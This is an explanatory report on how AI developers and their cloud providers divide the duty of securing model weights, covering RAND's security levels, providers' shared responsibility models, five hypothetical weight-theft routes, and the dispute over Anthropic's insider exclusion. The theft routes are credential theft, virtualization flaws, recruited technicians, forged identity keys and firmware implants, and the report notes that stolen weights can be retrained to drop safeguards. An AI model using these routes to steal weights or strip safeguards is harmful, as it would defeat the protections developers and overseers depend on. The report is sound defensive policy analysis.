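# Split security responsibility between AI developers and their cloud providers

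## What a frontier developer keeps in a rented data centre, and who might steal it

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial-intelligence models that are among the most capable available. Anthropic and OpenAI are the best-known examples, and both train and run most of their models on other companies' computers. These usually belong to a cloud provider, a company that rents out machines in its data centres. The largest providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) are called hyperscalers. The developer writes the model's software and decides who may use it, while the provider owns the building and the chips and employs the guards and technicians, so a thief can reach the model through either company.

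### Weights, and why a copy is enough

The thief wants the model weights, which are numbers stored in a set of files. A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions to predict the next piece of text. Those calculations also use other numbers, which have arbitrary values when training starts. Software compares each prediction with the real text, adjusts every value slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. The weights are the values left at the end.

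RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, studied how developers could protect these files. It put them ahead of everything else a developer owns because a thief who copies the weights avoids paying again for the data, methods and computing needed to build the model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would need only the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, and machines to run it. The architecture might be worked out from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model below half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Those prices are for models from 2023, and budgets have grown a great deal since. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion in the third quarter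 of 2026 alone, though that sum covers serving customers as well as training.

A developer also can't undo a theft. It can change a leaked password, but a stolen model runs on the thief's machines and never needs to contact the developer. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day, citing leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French developer Mistral in early 2024.

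Stolen weights can cause more than financial harm because many safeguards are separate from them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists protections meant to keep its Claude Opus 4.6 model from helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. They include programs that screen conversations as they happen, manual vetting of customers who get exemptions, and controls against theft of the weights. The screening and vetting work only while the model runs on servers Anthropic controls. A thief can run the model without them and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Newer models will overtake a stolen copy, but this limits the commercial damage more than the danger from weapons.

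The size of model weights favours the defender. An engineer can memorise an architecture, but RAND put frontier models in the range of terabytes. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second, and about six months if hardware caps the connection at one megabit per second.

### Training runs, stored files and serving copies

Developers keep weights on rented machines in three forms, and each gives a thief a different opening.

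A training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, with the weights spread across their memory and constantly changing. Machines fail often at that scale, so the software regularly saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint from late in the run is worth nearly as much as the finished model. The data centre also holds the training code, which contains the developer's methods.

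The developer then stores the finished weights as encrypted files. A thief needs both the files and the key, and few people have a legitimate reason to read the files in full. RAND advised developers to gather all copies onto a small number of closely watched systems. For protection against stronger attackers, it advised letting staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard.

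Serving users, by contrast, requires many copies of the model, because each group of chips that answers requests must hold a complete working copy. A popular service needs many such groups in many buildings, all reachable from the internet at any hour. RAND noted that this need for constant availability limits how far a developer can isolate a model. Using several cloud providers adds more copies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic has built software that spreads its work over four families of chips at different cloud providers. A model served this way is held in full by several companies, and a thief can target the one with the weakest defences.

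### Who hosts whom in late 2026

Anthropic's cloud providers are better documented than OpenAI's because Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before such a sale, to the securities regulator on 26 October. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the filing's terms for each supplier, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments as Anthropic amended them a week later. OpenAI has filed nothing comparable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (AIStockWire, 2026) pieced together OpenAI's contracts from suppliers' filings and company announcements, so the OpenAI figures below are less certain. Some hosts barely appear in filings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) found CoreWeave's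 contract with Anthropic in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings. Smaller hosts also keep entering the market. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported one such host's contract with OpenAI in November.

| Developer | Host | Disclosed commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | Sean |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Zinner |
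| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Zinner |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | Forlini |
| Anthropic | CoreWeave | About $6.8 billion | Cape Fear Advisors |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About $138 billion (the $248 billion total for both developers, less Anthropic's $110 billion) | AIStockWire |
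| OpenAI | CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion together | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 megawatts over six years | Dina |

These are promises of future spending, and they do not show which building holds which model, but they do show how quickly a developer's cloud providers can change. About half of OpenAI's total costs for 2025 still went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' account of its leaked financial statements. SpaceX disclosed its contract with Anthropic only in May 2026, when Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put it at $1.25 billion a month. By October, further deals had raised the maximum total to $120.5 billion. Zinner explained that either company can end those deals on 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in January and March 2027. Changing providers means copying weights onto the new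 provider's machines and making sure that none remain on the old one's.

Some hosts are young companies that still have to raise money or find a site. Cape Fear Advisors noted that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitments lapses if the cloud company Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. Anthropic has also started a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini described as essentially standing up its own data centres. Outside partners will still provide the land, power and buildings, manage the sites and lease the computing to Anthropic, so a second company will remain inside the security perimeter.

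Some cloud providers also compete with the developers they host or invest in them. Google develops its own Gemini models and rents machines to Anthropic. Microsoft hosts both Anthropic and OpenAI, but is also the third-largest buyer of computing in AIStockWire's tracker, with $70.9 billion contracted from others. Meta follows with $65.2 billion. Several hosts own shares in the developers they serve. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon and a $50 billion investment from it.

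### The developer's own service and the cloud's resale platform

When someone uses ChatGPT, or writes a program that calls Anthropic directly, the AI developer is an ordinary tenant of the cloud provider. It loads the weights onto rented machines, runs its own serving software, decides who gets access and bills the user. The provider supplies working machines and does not deal with the users.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also distribute AI models through their own catalogues, called Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry. A bank that already buys its computing from Amazon can choose a Claude model in Bedrock, send its requests to an Amazon address and pay for them on its Amazon bill. Depending on the deal, the provider may also run the serving software, in which case its own engineers operate the system that reads the weights.

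RAND lists five settings in which a developer must protect a model: training, research, the developer's internal use, a public interface, and deployment on the premises of a separate organisation that runs the model independently. The developer's own service is the public interface. A resale platform that the provider operates by itself is closer to the last setting, even if the machines stand in the same hall. Companies also differ in how they book sales through cloud partners. Anthropic includes them in its own revenue figure and OpenAI does not, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

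One provider can therefore hold two copies of the same model, one controlled by the developer and one by the provider itself. Both are equally valuable to a thief, but a dispute between the developer and the provider over who should have protected the model would differ depending on which copy was stolen.

### RAND's five security levels

The protection needed depends on who is trying to get in. A common scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which RAND introduced in its 2024 study. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should probably stop.

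| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Skilled individuals; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
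| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The most capable states, with a team dedicated to this one target |

State attackers, meaning governments' intelligence or military services and the groups that work for them, are in the top two rows. SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much effort the attacker makes. RAND described SL4 operations as ones that the leading states can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 operations are rare, expensive and tailored to a single victim.

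To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts estimated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. By the experts' estimates, eight of the methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states.

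The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers and much less about states, so the scale is least reliable for the attackers that matter most for frontier models. RAND thought its estimates might well be too low, since most of the advanced state operations known to its interviewees had never become public. It also warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially with time, and the scores are now more than two years old. The levels are best read as a shared vocabulary, which is about what RAND claimed for them, and not as a certification.

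RAND addressed its measures to AI developers, but many of those measures take place in a data centre that may belong to someone else. At SL1 the developer relies on its cloud provider's physical security. SL2 calls for guards and a visitor log, and SL3 for regular sweeps of the premises for intruders and hidden devices. At SL4 nobody may bring a device near the machines that store the weights, and hardware must limit how fast data can leave those machines. A developer that rents space cannot routinely search its provider's building. RAND also listed suppliers among the routes of attack, and a cloud provider is a developer's largest supplier. It is less clear who counts as an insider in a rented data centre. RAND's example was a company employee, but the technician who replaces a failed chip works for another company.

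Cloud providers publish a general division of security duties between themselves and their customers, but they wrote it for customers of every kind, few of whom own anything that a foreign intelligence service would make a top priority. For model weights, it leaves open whether the developer or the provider must carry out each protective task, and which of them has reason to do it well when the work is costly and the other can hardly tell whether it was done. It also leaves open who pays if the weights get out anyway.

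## How cloud providers divide security duties with their customers

Each large cloud provider publishes a shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between the provider and its customers. These models began partly as a warning to customers. In the Microsoft white paper *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing*, Simorjay (2017) wrote that many organisations mistakenly expected a move to the cloud to transfer most of their security duties to the provider. Even a provider's best defences won't help a customer whose staff choose easily guessed passwords. Current versions still contain much more about what the customer must do than about the provider's own work.

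### Where four providers draw the line

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides security duties with its customers under its *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which extends from the physical security of the building up to the virtualization layer, the software that splits one physical machine into several virtual ones. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers the operating system it installs on a rented machine, its applications, its firewall settings and its data. Some tasks fall to both companies. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure, the customer patches its own software, and each trains its own employees.

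The division of responsibility depends on the type of service, as Microsoft shows in a table of ten duties. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines and installs everything on them. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system, and with software as a service it supplies a finished application. The customer remains responsible for its data, settings and user identities in all three. With infrastructure as a service, Microsoft is responsible for only three of the ten duties: the physical hosts, the physical network and the data centre.

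CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, uses a simpler test. Its *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* makes clients responsible for whatever is within their "absolute control", including their data and the software they run. CoreWeave is responsible for the buildings, power, network, storage and processors.

Google Cloud accepts the same basic split but thinks it leaves customers with too little help. It offers what it calls "shared fate", which consists mainly of ready-made secure configurations, monitoring tools and closer advice. Shared fate also includes an insurance programme, in which customers can send data about their security to Munich Re and Allianz and get a quote. Despite the name, Google Cloud's description of shared fate contains no promise to bear part of a customer's loss.

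Google is more open than the others about where the split is unclear. It concedes that the two companies' duties during an incident "aren't easily defined", because many investigations need the provider's close cooperation. It also concedes that it is hard to settle who should deal with advanced persistent threats, which are skilled intruders, such as state attackers, who stay hidden in a network for a long time. Google attributes most cloud breaches to customers' configuration mistakes, so it makes sense that the published models concentrate on those. A frontier developer has to worry about these mistakes too, but also about attackers with the money to target the items in the bottom three rows of Microsoft's table.

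### From the building to the weights

The table below shows how the four providers' general rules apply to a developer's weights. "Bare machines" are rented servers, whole or virtual, on which the developer installs everything. In a managed cluster, the provider also runs the software that spreads programs across many machines, most commonly Kubernetes. Google classes its own Kubernetes product as platform as a service. The last column covers resale platforms that the provider alone operates.

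| Layer | Bare machines | Managed cluster | Resale platform run by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Firmware (software built into chips and circuit boards) | No entry; provider by implication | No entry; provider by implication | No entry; provider by implication |
| Virtualization | Provider, where there is any | Provider | Provider |
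| Operating system | Developer | Mostly provider | Provider |
| Access rights | Developer | Developer, though Google shares the management | Provider for the weights; the end customer for its own users |
| Data, including weights | Developer | Developer | Unclear between provider and developer |

None of the four providers lists firmware, so the firmware entries are inferred from their general promises to look after hardware. The row on access rights in a managed cluster also needs care, because the providers disagree slightly. Google describes managing these rights as a shared duty, while Microsoft's table makes the customer responsible for identities in every service.

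A bigger problem is that the rows aren't independent. Software in a lower layer can usually read what the layers above it keep in memory. The developer can encrypt its stored files, but an ordinary chip has to work on decrypted weights, which exposes them to the provider's layers underneath. Confidential computing aims to close this gap with hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory during use and proves to a remote party what software is running. Without it, the developer's security in the bottom row depends on how well the provider secures the first four.

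### When the cloud resells the model

When a developer uses a cloud provider's bare machines or managed clusters, it is the provider's customer. On a resale platform, the customer is another business, such as a bank that wants to use Claude, and the developer is one of the provider's suppliers. The published models of shared responsibility mostly leave out suppliers. Microsoft's version for AI separates the platform that runs a model from the application built on it and the way people use it, and places protection of the weights in the platform layer. But the two parties in this version are Microsoft and the business using the AI. Duties generally fall on whoever performs the tasks, which helps only once the companies have settled who that is.

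The division of security duties can vary even within one cloud. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two products that a customer can buy through the same AWS account. In Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the system that runs the model, and AWS handles login, permissions and billing. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the system that runs the model. Anthropic staff cannot access the Bedrock machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS puts each AI developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer can't enter.

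Microsoft's Foundry catalogue has the same two arrangements, depending on the developer. Claude can run there on Microsoft's machines, but Microsoft names Anthropic as the operator. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* also describes a version hosted by Anthropic, for customers who need features or models that the Azure version lacks. Microsoft itself runs inference for OpenAI's models on Azure (InfoQ, 2026). When the developer operates the system, duties are divided as in one of the first two columns of the table above. The third column applies only to copies that the provider operates.

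Bedrock's locked account keeps the bank's prompts out of Anthropic's reach, but it also prevents Anthropic from monitoring the machines that hold a full copy of its model. If someone copied the weights out, Anthropic would probably have to hear about it from AWS. Compliance needs still push customers towards this arrangement. Anthropic directs organisations that need FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, to Bedrock. Gregor Beuster, a practitioner quoted by InfoQ, expected Anthropic's role as operator on Azure to cause friction in German companies, where OpenAI's models are much easier to get approved.

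The most serious attempt to write the developer into the model comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), approved in May, divides an AI system into five layers and assigns the work to eight roles. Three matter for weights:

- The model provider develops and trains the model, and validates its security.
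- The model-serving role runs the model, checks what goes in and out, and uses isolated or confidential computing environments.
- The platform provider supplies the machines and secures them against unauthorised access.

One company can fill several roles. Anthropic provides and serves the model on Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS serves it on Bedrock. Dividing duties by role improves on a two-party table because readers can see when the operator changes. CoSAI also says each component should have exactly one accountable party, a rule that is meant to stop companies from blaming each other after an incident.

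The framework applies its rule inconsistently. For plain rented machines, its summary table makes the customer fully accountable for every layer but also marks every layer as managed by the provider. The appendix is clearer and makes the cloud provider accountable for compute infrastructure. But CoSAI also gives the model provider the task of securing its training infrastructure, which for most frontier developers is the cloud provider's compute. The framework mentions model theft only in a sample prompt that readers can give a chatbot to work out who owns the risk. This is understandable, because CoSAI wrote mainly for hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI, but the owner of the weights has to work out the division alone.

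### Four things "responsible" can mean

Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible," which can describe the company whose staff perform a task, the one that has to make sure the task was done, the one a regulator will question, or the one that pays if the task goes wrong. The providers' tables deal almost entirely with who performs each task.

Customers have limited ways to check what their provider does. AWS tells customers to use its compliance documents when they evaluate the controls it manages, and AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* adds that outside auditors regularly test its side. CoSAI recommends that customers ask a cloud provider for a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor assesses whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Such a report is useful evidence about routine controls, but customers who rely on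 it still haven't inspected the building or tested the virtualization layer themselves. The standard auditors ordinarily apply may also fall well short of what is needed against a state attacker.

Anthropic requires human review of prompts and answers as a condition of access to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but on Bedrock, AWS carries out this requirement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its own staff may review them, but AWS does not pass any of them to Anthropic. Anthropic therefore can't read the material to check how well the reviewers did. A developer that wanted extra safeguards for its model weights on Bedrock would be in much the same position.

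The customer usually remains answerable to its regulators, even for tasks it has handed to the provider. AWS lists "applicable laws and regulations" among the customer's responsibilities. Microsoft takes responsibility for securing AI infrastructure and model hosting but leaves regulatory compliance to the customer. Google describes the payment-card industry's security rules as shared between provider and customer, and it lets customers use the controls they inherit from it as part of their evidence for auditors and regulators. These are the providers' positions, and a legislature could divide responsibility differently.

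CoSAI says its framework sets no consequences for failure and leaves liability to law, contracts and company policy. Contracts often include a liability cap, which limits what one party can owe the other. A provider can therefore be responsible for every layer beneath the model weights and still owe only a small part of the losses if the weights are stolen.

### Five breach cases

The five example breaches test how well the tables assign responsibility when a state attacker tries to steal a developer's model weights. The last column shows which company is responsible for preventing each breach under the providers' published responsibility models, assuming the developer is an ordinary tenant. Cases A and D resemble breaches that cloud customers have already suffered.

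| Case | How the attacker gets in | Who must prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Steals the login of a developer's employee | Developer |
| B | Exploits a flaw in the provider's virtualization layer | Provider |
| C | Recruits a technician in the data centre | Provider |
| D | Forges logins with a key from the provider's own identity system | Disputable |
| E | Tampers with firmware at a chip supplier | No direct answer |

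The tables were designed for thefts like **Case A**, in which an attacker steals the login of an employee who has permission to read the weights, and the cloud's systems release the files because the login is valid. Every provider leaves access policies to the customer, so the developer should have required stronger proof of identity or given fewer people the permission. Responsibility is less clear once the theft is under way. Google includes stolen credentials in its discussion of incidents where duties are hard to define, and the provider may hold records that the developer needs to trace the thief. On Bedrock, no Anthropic employee's login opens the account that holds the model, so the attacker would need an AWS login, and the failure to protect it would be AWS's.

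In **case B** the attacker rents a virtual machine that happens to share a physical server with the developer's, breaks through the software separating the two, and reads the weights from memory. AWS takes responsibility for the virtualization layer, and Simorjay assigned it to the provider as early as 2017. Microsoft's current table has no row for it, though "physical hosts" could cover it. A developer that rents whole servers doesn't share them with other customers, so it is less exposed to this attack. But CoSAI expects whoever serves the model to run it in an isolated or confidential environment, and a developer running its own service has that duty. The provider would be at fault for the flaw, and the developer perhaps for not having encrypted the memory. More than one party can therefore be at fault for a breach even if each component has a single owner. CoSAI accepts this in its example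 of a manipulated chatbot, where four parties are each accountable for a different control.

The division of duties in **Case C** looks just as clear, but the providers' tables don't specify how good the protection has to be. The technician has a badge and a reason to open the server racks, and also works for someone else. AWS customers "fully inherit" physical controls from AWS, which also trains its own employees, and Simorjay called physical security the one duty that belongs wholly to the provider. Screening that keeps out thieves with criminal records may do nothing against someone whom an intelligence service approached after five years in the job. The published models give the developer no right to vet the technicians itself. They also set no standard for vetting, so a provider could fulfill every duty in its table and still lose the weights this way.

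The tables work worst for **case D**, at least among the attacks they seem to cover. When an employee logs in, the provider's identity system issues a digital token and signs it with a secret key. Other systems check the signature and trust the token. An attacker who gets the key can sign a token in any employee's name, without stealing a password or touching the developer's systems. Microsoft's table assigns "identities and users" to the customer. Read literally, that makes the developer responsible for this attack, which can't be sensible because the developer never had the key. Simorjay drew a distinction that the table lacks, between the customer's duty to configure features such as two-step login and Microsoft's duty to make sure that the identity service works.

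CoSAI's framework leaves room for dispute over whether the developer or the cloud provider should have protected the key. Its table lists the cloud provider as "responsible" for identity and access management, the organisation using the system as "accountable", and the model provider as "not involved". A frontier developer running its own model on rented machines is both the model provider and the organisation using the system, so the table labels it both "accountable" and "not involved". The better answer is that the cloud provider should have protected the key, and AWS's phrase "security of the cloud" supports this, but the developer's lawyers would have to argue for it because no row in the table settles the question.

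**Case E** involves a third company, the hardware supplier. A state alters the firmware of a chip or circuit board before the supplier ships it, the cloud provider installs the part, and the developer loads its weights onto the compromised machine. Firmware starts before the operating system, so the developer's security software may never detect the change. The provider has a stronger duty than the developer because it chose and installed the part. CoreWeave explicitly makes its own teams responsible for its processors. But the tables divide duties only between the provider and the developer, and omit the supplier. None of the four providers specifies how it inspects what suppliers deliver, or who is responsible for an implant that a reasonable inspection would have missed.

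CoSAI's supply chain layer covers the model's supply chain, which consists of training data, development tools and the model itself. Its minimum evidence for a model provider includes a software bill of materials (an inventory of the components inside a product). For a cloud provider, the minimum is a SOC 2 report, a summary of penetration tests and commitments on incident response. A developer that collected all the evidence listed for cloud providers would still have no inventory of the firmware on the servers that hold its model weights.

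## Whether a developer's security promises cover its cloud provider's staff

The cloud providers' tables don't specify how carefully a provider must vet its data-centre technicians. A developer could address this by promising to protect its weights against certain kinds of thief, wherever it keeps them. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In November 2025, Anthropic staff and an outside critic argued publicly about whether the promise covered people who work for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Much of the argument was about who counts as an "insider".

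### The promise of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. It called for protections named AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) on models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 is Anthropic's label and differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 that month, as a precaution.

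Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the security standard in full. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and Anthropic listed the attackers it meant.

| Kind of attacker | Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| States | Broad campaigns that don't single out Anthropic | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic, including by compromising insiders |
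| Other outsiders | Activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws |
| Insiders | "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have or can request such access, and insiders working for a state |

Version 2.2 was the first to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Until then Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards,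 than from theft. Anthropic also said that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the weights.

Having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely, but it doesn't limit how many people could use the stolen model, since a single thief can post the files online.

Anthropic also had to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. In May 2025 it reported that partners must have security controls equivalent to its own, including access approval, audit logs and "insider threat protections". It published only a one-sentence list of these requirements.

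### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), makes four claims:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and none of its exclusions exempts the teams of its own cloud providers.
2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
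3. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude.
4. A competent team with that access could copy the weights without much difficulty.

If all four are true, Anthropic was not highly protected against an attacker on its own list.

The claim about exclusions depends on two readings of the policy. Everyone Habryka had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He also doubted that a cloud provider could be one of the ten or so exceptionally capable groups, because a provider stealing from its own building wouldn't need state backing or an unknown software flaw. If Amazon and Google qualified on general skill, he thought, far more than ten organisations would too.

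Habryka inferred the weights' location from the many regions in which AWS and Google Cloud offered Claude, and from that day's announcement that Microsoft would offer it too. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report supports this inference fairly well. It said Claude Opus 4.6 was available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as well as Anthropic's own service. The report did not identify the buildings or describe any special protection they had. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to have camera feeds or tamper-proof records of who had approached the machines. Even if it did, Anthropic would struggle to confirm that the provider had told the truth about where the machines were. A team with an executive's backing could alter an access log, or start a new copy of the model on a machine of its choosing.

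The claim that such a team could then copy the weights is harder to assess. Habryka argued that computers are generally hard to defend against someone who can open them up, and pointed to Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which recommends protections that most data centres had not adopted. Another participant replied that standing next to a server is very different from getting into it. AWS designed its Nitro servers to give its own staff no way to reach customer data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claim to have done so. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. Neither he nor the other participant pointed to a test on a machine running Claude.

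Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He compared the scandal that would follow to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. These odds matter a great deal for how much harm to expect, but much less for whether Anthropic kept its word, because it had promised protection against types of attacker regardless of how likely each was to try. Habryka did not call Anthropic's choice reckless. He mainly wanted to know whether the RSP constrained the company at all.

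He also suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than the other two companies' and that Anthropic's new partnership with Microsoft had therefore exposed the weights to ordinary outside attackers. He put this in a postscript because he was much less sure of it, and he offered no evidence beyond Microsoft's reputation.

### What Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, commented on the post that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, with no exceptions for the clouds. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether that meant no provider could extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

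The two answers are compatible, but together they amount to a weaker promise than the first seems to be on its own. Anthropic can apply the same standard in every data centre and still exclude the people Habryka worried about from it.

Holden Karnofsky, who had also worked on Anthropic's misalignment report (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), wrote that the threat was out of scope and that people at a provider could count as insiders. He said the definition of insider threats from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, was closer to his reading than to Habryka's. He thought it natural to group people with authorised access together, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and a company has its own motives for keeping the group small and vetted. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. For models at that level of capability,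 he was mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought it was enough to stop most opportunistic thieves.

That is a reasonable account of what the security was for, and Habryka largely accepted it, but he objected that readers of the policy could not have known this. The policy lists corporate espionage teams as covered, and nothing in it indicates that the companies best placed to steal the weights are exempt.

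### Dozens of people or thousands

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while Habryka and the others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that most of these people would be inside Anthropic, and that he didn't think thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

They were counting different groups. Anthropic had defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had "persistent access" to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. A technician who repairs the servers has access to such a system without permission to read its files. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the policy was worded that way.

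His clarification narrowed the exclusion but also weakened his first reply. If only authorised people count as sophisticated insiders, most provider staff do not, and Anthropic's promise covers theft by them. Karnofsky accepted this. He wrote that he considered partner employees with physical access but no authorised access to the weights to be in scope, and that he had the impression Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that the decision wasn't his and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka lowered his estimate of how many people were a concern to hundreds, or perhaps only tens. Neither of them based a figure on staff records.

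By the end, three readings of the same footnote were in play.

| Who is a sophisticated insider | A technician at the provider acts alone | The provider's executives order the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people with access to the systems | Covered | Covered |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to the systems | Excluded | Excluded |
| Anyone, at any company, authorised to access the weights | Covered | Covered, unless someone authorised takes part |

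The text of version 2.2 fits Habryka's reading best. Anthropic attached the footnote on insiders to the words "internal employees", and in its changelog it justified the exclusion by citing the small number of "employees" who might be able to steal a model. RAND's study, which Anthropic names as guidance, also uses company employees as examples of insiders, although one participant noted that the "e.g." before those examples leaves room for others.

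The reading based on access to the systems also has some support, because the footnote classifies insiders by what they can access and doesn't mention who employs them. Anthropic used the word "insider" more loosely when it required partners to have insider threat protections, which must be aimed at the partners' own staff, but it is hard to see why it would require them if it regarded those staff as outside the standard. Karnofsky's later reading is probably the most sensible as policy, but it depends on the word "authorised", which isn't in the footnote.

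On Habryka's reading of "insider", Anthropic promised protection against its cloud providers' staff. Whether it broke that promise depends on the disputed claim that a provider's team could copy the weights.

### From version 3 to the August 2026 Risk Report

Habryka most favoured an explicit exemption for major computing providers. Failing that, he suggested that Anthropic use a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the point. He also said the exchange had made him doubt that the policy should include so much specific detail.

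Anthropic replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. The later text is much less detailed. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force from 8 July 2026, does not list the attackers that ASL-3 must stop. For models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it says include "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic says it dropped the older lists of required controls because they had proved too rigid.

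The Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, now describe the scope of the protection. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or track and report noteworthy changes. This is more flexible than a fixed standard because Anthropic can narrow the protection and disclose the change afterwards. An Anthropic employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The officer also interprets the policy, and so would decide any further dispute over what "insider" means.

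In its February 2026 report, published three months after the dispute, Anthropic kept the main exclusions, putting state programmes that specifically target the company, the ten or so strongest non-state groups and sophisticated insiders out of scope. Corporate espionage stayed in scope. The definition of a sophisticated insider still depended on access to systems that process weights and did not mention who employs the person. But the report no longer attached the definition to the phrase "internal employees", which removed the strongest textual argument for Habryka's reading. The new wording made it easier for Anthropic to exclude provider staff, although it still had not said that it did.

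Anthropic's reason for the exclusions had also changed, from how much protection its models needed to how much it could provide. In May 2025 it argued that the risks from its models did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against such insiders and the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

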